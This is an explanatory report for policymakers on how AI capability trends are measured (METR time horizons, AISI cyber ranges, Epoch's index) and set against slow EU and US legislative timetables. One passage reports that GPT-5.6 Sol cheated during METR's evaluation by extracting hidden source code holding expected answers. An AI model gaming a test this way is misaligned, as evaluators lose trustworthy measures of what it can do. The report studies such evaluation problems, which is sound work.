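# Reporting AI capability trends, rather than single-model results, to government officials

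## Why one model's results go out of date before a rule takes effect

Governments learn what AI models can do mainly from capability evaluations, which test a model on a defined set of tasks. Evaluators usually report the results one model at a time. Some now also report how fast results change from one model to the next, on the grounds that a law takes years to draft and apply while a new leading model appears every few weeks. Much of this work comes from the US nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

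In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic had announced on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the main test, an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

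AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the April checkpoint had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap this wide in favour of the newer one would still occur in nearly one comparison in five (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). But the Cooling Tower completions also favour the newer checkpoint, and AISI treats it as the stronger one, noting that a notable jump does not always need a new model release. Both results carry the same model name, so an official who put "3 in 10" into a briefing in April had an old figure by May, even though no new product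 had come out.

By the end of the year, the test looked easy. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the models succeeded in every run they completed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

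In April, AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. Eight months later, models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, and that caveat needed rewriting, though perhaps only in part. Help Net Security reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that the range's machines had automated protection but no security team responded to the attack, and that a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

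### Snapshots, trend claims and the decisions they serve

Each of these results is a snapshot of one model at one time, and the test set-up usually limits the result. In April, AISI limited Mythos Preview to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still improving when the model reached that limit. The 3 in 10 result therefore probably underestimated what that checkpoint could do, even on the day of the test.

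A trend claim is a statement about how fast measured capability changes across successive models. For example, AISI estimated internally in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Such claims normally track frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is, because newer models are more capable.

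The decision whether to release a particular model, and with what safeguards, depends on what that model can do. Knowing that the field's capabilities double every few months does not help much, because a new model can be well above or below the fitted curve. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both far above AISI's fitted curve. A release decision also applies for only a short time. The people who make it can ask for another test when the next checkpoint arrives, and the decision more or less lapses when the model goes out of use.

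Most of the models that a statute, technical standard or multi-year budget will apply to do not exist when officials settle its text. The rate of progress therefore matters more for these decisions than the latest result. AISI says it tracks rates to inform how governments prepare for frontier AI. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Fox advises them to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it.

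Fox gives the example of a model whose time horizon METR put at 12 hours, meaning that it can complete tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, with a 50% success rate. Fox says the true figure might be 16 hours, but that the difference would hardly matter. Going from 12 to 16 hours takes about 0.4 of a doubling, so at the seven-month doubling time Fox cites, the error shifts the curve by less than three months. Although that is a lot for someone deciding about this model next week, it is very little for someone writing a rule that will take effect in three years.

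A trend is calculated from single-model results, so it has the same faults they do. AISI calls its exponential curve an imperfect model, neither a prediction nor a law, and adds that the evidence does not show when AI will reach a particular level. A single result is therefore better than a trend where a single result is enough, as it is for a lot of government business. Legislation cannot follow single results closely, but official guidance can. The NCSC, for example, published its advice to British organisations as a companion to AISI's December post.

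### Two timetables

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force a little over three years later, on 1 August 2024, and its duties phase in after that. According to the law firm CMS (2026), the bans on certain practices and the rules on staff training ("AI literacy") applied from February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models from August 2025. The duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

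Even the postponement was slow by the standards of AI development. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The process took just over eight months even though, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the negotiators treated the high-risk dates "with utmost priority". About the same amount of time passed between AISI's April report on The Last Ones and its December report on Zero Energy.

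US states have somewhat shorter timetables. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The audit requirements in Illinois's SB 315 start in 2028.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) into one number per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used the index to identify the top-scoring model at each date since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Including that change, the lead had changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4, at 98 days.

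The table below shows the two timetables side by side. The right-hand column names the leader on Epoch's index at each date, for the dates its data cover.

| Date | Step in the law | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | before Epoch's comparison begins |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans and AI-literacy rules apply | o1 |
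| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose model rules apply | o3-pro (GPT-5 overtook it five days later) |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the amendment | Gemini 3 Pro, released the day before |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendment enters into force | GPT-5.5 Pro, on data to June |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems | |
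| 2028 | Illinois audit requirements start | |
| 2 August 2028 | EU duties apply to high-risk AI in products | |

The seven-week figure is easy to overinterpret because Epoch counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader. When GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, it led by 1.3 points, while the uncertainty interval around each score was more than nine points wide. Epoch says several models would have held the lead moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. Turnover also partly reflects competition, since three companies overtaking one another in small steps would change the leader often without much progress. The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, notes that the jumps between leaders have become smaller as well as more frequent.

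Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points in the seven weeks a model typically leads. An official who relies on results for last month's leader is therefore hardly out of date. But the gains add up. Between September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, and April 2026, the top score rose from about 137 to about 161, and the uncertainty intervals for the two scores are far apart.

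Epoch AI finds that benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models solve nearly everything on them and the scores no longer distinguish between models. The AI Act's first high-risk duties apply three years and four months after the Act's entry into force. If the drafters had written a score on a 2024 benchmark into the Act, the benchmark would probably have been useless for ranking frontier models before anyone had to comply.

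### How much can change during the wait

If a measured quantity grows exponentially, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over a wait of *T* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. After two doubling times, for example, it has quadrupled. Evaluators get *d* by fitting a curve to the results of past models.

The values of *d* in the table below are all close to published estimates. AISI derives 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks since late 2024. Fox gives about seven months for METR's longer record. In November 2025, AISI's own estimate for cyber tasks was eight months. The 40-month row covers the wait from August 2024 to December 2027.

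| Length of wait | *d* = 4 months | *d* = 7 months | *d* = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median lead on Epoch's index) | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.15-fold |
| Eight months (the EU amendment) | 4-fold | 2.2-fold | 2-fold |
| 40 months (AI Act in force to first high-risk duties) | about 1,000-fold | about 50-fold | 32-fold |

The table illustrates how sensitive the result is to *d*, the doubling time, and its bottom row is not a forecast. Over seven weeks, a doubling time of four months gives almost the same result as one of eight. Over 40 months, the eight-month doubling time gives 32-fold growth and the four-month one gives 1,024-fold growth, because *d* is in the exponent and halving it squares the growth. A model that starts with one-hour tasks would reach tasks that take most of a working week with 32-fold growth, and about half a working year with 1,024-fold growth. A legislator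 might well want different rules in each case.

AISI's own estimates show that the spread does not come from picking extreme values. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI revised its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7. That change raises the projected growth over 40 months from 32-fold to about 365-fold, on three months' worth of new evidence and analysis. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came in above the revised trend, and AISI said it could not yet tell whether they were a one-off or the start of faster growth.

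The formula also assumes that *d* stays constant for the whole wait, and there is no strong reason to expect that. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers it plausible that progress between now and 2030 slows or levels off, continues at the present rate, or speeds up dramatically. The formula can still give an official a rough idea of how wrong a rule could be if its drafters assume that capability will stand still. It also shows that any single multiple for 2027 depends heavily on the chosen value of *d*.

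### The pacing problem, and rules that do not depend on a score

The worry that law lags behind technology is much older than large AI models. David Collingridge gave it its best-known form, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. Gary Marchant and other legal scholars later called the gap in speed between innovation and regulation the "pacing problem".

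Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" similar to Collingridge's. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Trend claims help those who act early by giving them some information about later models before those models exist. But the claims cover only what the tests measure, and Collingridge was concerned with foreseeing effects on society, which is much harder than foreseeing test scores.

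Much of the law is unaffected by outdated evaluation results. The EU's high-risk requirements deal with bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A recruitment tool that discriminates breaks the same rule whether its underlying model can complete three steps of a simulated cyberattack or all 32. The duties to support AI literacy among staff and to mark synthetic images and text also don't depend on how capable the model is.

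Some legal duties can become stricter as technology improves. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Adequacy depends partly on whether the safeguards match the state of the art, so the requirement can rise without another vote in Parliament.

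The postponement is weak evidence for the pacing problem, at least in its usual form, because the European Union's stated reasons don't involve models outgrowing the law's requirements. The EU says that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

The same amendment shows one limit of this defence of capability-neutral rules. Its recitals justify the new ban by citing technological and social developments since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of "nudification" apps. The list of banned practices was out of date within about two years because people had started doing something on a large scale that it did not cover, not because it relied on an old test score. The Act also contains at least one number that can go out of date. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25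 computing operations, and it lets the Commission change that figure.

Work done to meet a legal duty can also become outdated even though the duty has not changed. Engadget reported that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A company with a standing legal duty to manage its cyber risks may have met it in 2025 by assessing the threat from the best models at the time. On the NCSC's advice, it now has to redo that analysis.

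## How test results become a doubling time

Evaluators get a doubling time by fitting two curves. The first converts a single model's passes and failures into a time horizon, measured in a skilled person's working time, not the model's running time. The second is a line through the time horizons of successive models, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR introduced the method in March 2025 in Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. AISI applies a similar method to cyber tasks.

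### Timing people, then testing models

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, using only examples to work out the conversion rules. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores all the answers.

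METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them doing the tasks. The recorded length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which one slow worker affects less than the ordinary average. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, but the data for long tasks are thinner than that total suggests. Nearly a third of the attempts were at tasks of 30 seconds or less. On the other tasks, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286, and only the successes count towards the recorded times. Twenty-one tasks had no human timing, so researchers estimated their length.

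The people were also new to the code they worked on. When METR timed fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" takes a capable new hire two hours, but perhaps takes someone who knows the project less than half an hour.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, using a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it act over many steps. METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. For the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, the pass mark is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours.

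Repeated runs add limited information because a model tends to pass a given task every time or never. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In their October 2026 reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures if the runs were independent. The actual share was 83%. Running a model 80 times instead of eight would therefore do little to make up for having too few tasks.

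### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along a logistic curve, a smooth slope from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and ln is the natural logarithm. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from one hour to two. For each model separately, the fitting software finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

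The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate *q*:

*t*(*q*) = *h* × (1/*q* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For an 80% success rate, the bracket equals one quarter. If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.86, its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Its predicted success rate is 36% on two-hour tasks and 20% on five-hour tasks. This gap between the two horizons is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

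Officials who compare figures from different evaluators need to check the success rate behind each one first. AISI reports 80% horizons and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes on its cyber tasks. On the software tasks in METR's original suite, the same model had a 50% horizon of about two hours. These figures do not contradict each other, because they use different success rates and different kinds of task.

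The success rate makes much less difference to the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. If every model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, both horizons double at the same rate. A regulator might be more interested in a 99% horizon, but METR does not report one. METR says that measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

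### From time horizons to a rate

The last step is an ordinary straight-line fit. For each frontier model, the evaluator takes the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon *h* and plots it against the release date *D*, in days:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × *D*

Each increase of one on the left-hand side is one doubling, so the slope *b* is the number of doublings per day and the doubling time is 1/*b* days. If *b* is 0.005, for example, the doubling time is 200 days.

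Kwa and colleagues fitted this line to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. They got the interval by repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times on random redraws of the task families, tasks and runs. The interval shows how much the estimate might change with another sample of similar tasks, but it does not cover the possibility that all the tasks differ systematically from real work.

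Two models are enough to show the arithmetic. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised table that gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 877 days later. The horizon grew 61-fold in that time, which is about 5.9 doublings (log₂ 61 ≈ 5.9). Dividing 877 by 5.9 gives about 148 days per doubling.

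METR's interval for GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and its interval for GPT-5 from 117 to 480 minutes. Pairing opposite ends of the two intervals gives doubling times from 107 to 215 days. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, because the errors for the two models are linked. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks makes both models look better.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. For instance, if METR had timed its own maintainers instead of outside contractors, all the horizons might have been several times shorter, with the same doubling time. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon.

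ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached the same conclusion by allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual models' horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3.

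But the argument holds only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and the slope would be wrong too.

### Why published doubling times differ

The table below lists the main estimates. The last column converts each doubling time into growth over a year.

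| Tasks | Success rate | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR software, 170 tasks (2025) | 50% | 2019 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4-fold |
| METR software, 228 tasks (January 2026) | 50% | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR software, 228 tasks (January 2026) | 50% | 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| METR software, 228 tasks (January 2026) | 50% | 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
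| AISI cyber (November 2025) | 50% and 80% | not stated | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI cyber (February 2026) | 80% | late 2024 | 4.7 months | 6-fold |
| METR software, as fitted by AISI (May 2026) | 80% | late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7-fold |

Three of the rows use the same METR table and differ only in their starting date. The two-model example shows the effect of the starting date. The GPT-4 version of November 2023 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, practically the same as that of the original version from eight months earlier. Starting from the later version leaves the number of doublings almost unchanged but shortens the period by eight months, so the doubling time falls from 148 days to 109.

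The current doubling time may be 89 days and the 196-day figure a historical rate, but the shorter window has much less data behind it. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their own trend for 2024 and 2025 because it used only seven frontier models, and METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure. Choosing the starting date after seeing the data is also risky, because a line that starts where the points seem to bend upwards will give a faster rate whether the bend is real or noise. But a line that starts in 2019 includes years when companies built models quite differently, so an official is better off with both numbers.

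Changing the tasks can affect the doubling time as much as changing the dates. For the January 2026 table, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the suite to 228. The original GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% on the new suite and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. The doubling time calculated from those two models alone fell from 188 days to 148. For all the models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the two suites probably measure slightly different trends because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

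METR has also corrected an error in its software, which had penalised large values of *β* and so made every fitted curve slightly too flat (METR, 2026). A very capable model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so most of the data lie to the left of its 50% point. A curve that is too flat then reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

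A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which is small for a trend that spans many doublings. If GPT-5's horizon had fallen by the full 20% and GPT-4's had stayed the same, the two-model doubling time would have risen from 148 days to 156. Poleg, in *Old/New*, reports doubling times from METR's later results file of about 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023. These are close to the January figures, but the later file also includes newer models, so the comparison does not show the effect of the correction alone.

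AISI's estimates rest on even less data. AISI timed people on just over a third of its cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. To check whether one unusual model was driving the 4.7-month figure, AISI refitted the line with each model left out in turn. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it does not seem to depend heavily on any one model. This range is not a confidence interval, because every refit used the same tasks, and AISI says a larger sample of long tasks could raise or lower its horizons.

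To compare models over time, AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget in its simulated-network tests. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the limit probably makes growth look slower. The 4.7-month doubling time describes how fast models improve with a small token budget, which may not be what matters to someone planning for well-funded attackers.

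AISI's fit to METR's software results gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to AISI's own cyber estimate. This agreement is some evidence for the cyber estimate, since METR uses different tasks and human timings. But it is limited evidence because software and cyber skills overlap, both trend lines use mostly the same models, and AISI chose the same starting point and success rate for both. METR's own figure of 89 days, or about 2.9 months, came from largely the same software tasks, with an earlier start and a 50% success rate.

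### When models outgrow the tasks

To put an upper limit on a model's time horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails. Once models reach the suite's measurement ceiling by passing nearly every task, the confidence interval around a time horizon widens sharply, because there is little data on the task length at which success rates fall.

Claude Opus 4.6 got close to that point in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure literally. In a progress report for the same month, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes Joel Becker of METR, who said that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6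 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

Near the ceiling, the formula clearly becomes less reliable. Even minor modelling choices begin to matter, and better results can produce a lower horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and the logistic curve could fit those failures only by flattening, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

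The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the gap mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

The human times for long tasks are another weak point. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest times on the list are likely to be overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Allowing for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that the size of the adjustment is very uncertain. Most of the alternatives it tried gave a lower horizon than the published one, but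 they generally stayed inside the published interval.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart. It gave the model's horizon only as "at least 16 hours" and noted on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This lower limit shows that the model is very capable, but a straight-line fit needs an actual value. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a software economics paper that extends METR's trend, follows METR's rule and leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours.

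That rule is sensible, but it can make the fitted trend too slow as models approach the ceiling. Suppose two new models both have a true horizon of 15 hours, and random error puts one at 11 hours and the other at 20. The fit includes the 11-hour result and excludes the 20-hour one.

AISI's cyber suite has the same problem. Even with the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview passed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and it passed the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate horizons. These two models rose above AISI's trend line, but their horizons are the ones it can measure least well, so AISI can be fairly sure that they beat the trend but not by how much.

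OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different difficulty, because it cheated. In its June 2026 evaluation of the model, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
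|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Going from 11.3 hours to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. None of the three scoring rules is clearly right. Scoring the attempts as failures understates the model's ability if it could have done the tasks honestly. Scoring them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and leaving them out removes several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

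METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to assess one model, but the result is not independent evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to interpret it.

The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would set aside several weeks for such a task.

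METR has since updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new version includes tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities still follow an exponential path in the updated chart.

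METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days all predate this update. A briefing that quotes one of them should name the version of the suite used to calculate it. The January revision was a much smaller change than adding a new class of longer tasks, yet it changed the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

### What the statistical criticism changes

By late 2025, critics had pointed out that the original suite contained only 14 tasks of one to four hours. Frontier models' horizons were in that range for much of the year. In METR's January 2026 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, just over three and a half hours. With so few tasks, passing one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Short descriptions of the tasks were also public, so a developer could have trained its model on similar problems,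 whether or not it meant to influence the chart.

The enlarged suite largely supports the critics on single models, because it changed GPT-5's horizon by more than half. A lead author on METR's original paper also agrees that people read too much precision into these numbers, in a January 2026 note on the method's limits (METR, 2026).

The trend held up better, though the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, only just falls within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR notes that this is a weak test because the old and new suites share most of their tasks. The claim that horizons double every few months therefore withstands the small-sample criticism, but changing the tasks shifts the estimate by about as much as the difference between four months and five and a half.

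The logistic fit does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian emphasise, and nothing in the formula forces the points to lie near a straight line when plotted against time. If the same models had come out at half the pace, they would have had the same horizons and the doubling time would have been twice as long. This answers a more radical objection, that the method produces exponential growth by construction. Critics based that objection on the finding that much of METR's trend can be reproduced from just each model's overall pass rate and the list of task lengths, which they took to mean that the logistic curve produced most of the trend. The finding does show that a time horizon contains little information beyond an average score, though it has the advantage of expressing that score in units people can understand.

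The standard method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate the shape of the relationship. Difficulty for these models rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range, but it hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks.

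To check that this was not just a flexible curve fitting noise, they repeatedly fitted their models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth. Their versions did better than a straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. The gain came mostly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For some of these, the new horizon lay outside METR's original 95% interval. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

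So the same proportional increase in human time does not always represent the same amount of progress. On Nguyen and Fithian's corrected scale, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon, the starting point of the two-model example, is in the flat stretch. That figure is hard to interpret in human terms because GPT-4 would have had similar success on tasks several times as long.

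The exponential pattern remains despite this, and Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge it. They also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (an *R*² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), so METR's chart seems to track improvement in ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

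The relationship between difficulty and the time a task takes a human is roughly straight for tasks of up to about a day, but there is no particular reason for it to stay that way for tasks of a week or a month. If difficulty flattened out again, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement. If it became steeper, steady improvement would look like a slowdown. This is now a practical question because METR's November update includes longer tasks. Evaluators could check by publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the trend.

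### Rates without a human unit

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does not use human timing, so it avoids that problem. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together from the pattern of scores, with statistics similar to those Nguyen and Fithian used. Its rate of about 14 points a year is therefore not measured in units of human time.

A steady rise in points can describe the same progress as exponential growth, even though it may look slower. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the index is closer to the logarithm of a time horizon than to the time horizon itself. Nguyen and Fithian's comparison shows this for METR's data, where equal steps in ability scores correspond to equal multiples in time horizons. Two advisers may therefore agree even if one tells an official "14 points a year" and the other says "doubling every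 few months".

The index depends less on a handful of long tasks, and it can be extended without paying programmers for weeks of work. But a point has no meaning outside the index. The zero on this kind of scale is arbitrary, so a rise from 140 to 154 is not a 10% improvement in anything. To explain a 14-point difference, an adviser has to name two models that far apart and describe what one can do that the other cannot. "Tasks that take a skilled person four hours" needs less explanation, even if the four hours are uncertain.

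METR itself used a rate with no human unit when it studied progress inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on an index of benchmarks Anthropic uses had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company made about as much progress in one year as it previously had in two.

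Such a ratio is easy to understand, and the arbitrary size of a point cancels out. But it depends on two time windows instead of one, because the earlier rate is also an estimate. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison. The ratio also depends on where the recent window ends. The technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given the speed-up as 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

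## Dating when models cross thresholds and how soon others follow

Evaluators can also measure progress without fitting a curve. They pick a level of performance, such as the average score of biology PhDs on a set of questions, and give the same questions to each new model. They date the threshold crossing to the release of the first model that reaches that level. This date stays correct however good later models become. The measurement ceiling is also less of a problem, because evaluators only need questions of about the chosen difficulty, even if the newest models answer them easily.

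To judge the speed of progress, an official needs at least two dates, either for two levels on the same test or for two groups of models that reach the same level.

### AISI's record of crossings

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems since November 2023. It focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The report omits model and company names because AISI wanted to show the general trend, not to rank developers. As a result, outsiders cannot check the date when models crossed a threshold against a particular release.

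Many of the charts have a step line showing the best score so far, which rises only when a model beats all its predecessors. AISI normally ran each task 10 times per model. It also tested human experts, mostly PhD holders, on the same chemistry and biology questions, and they scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry.
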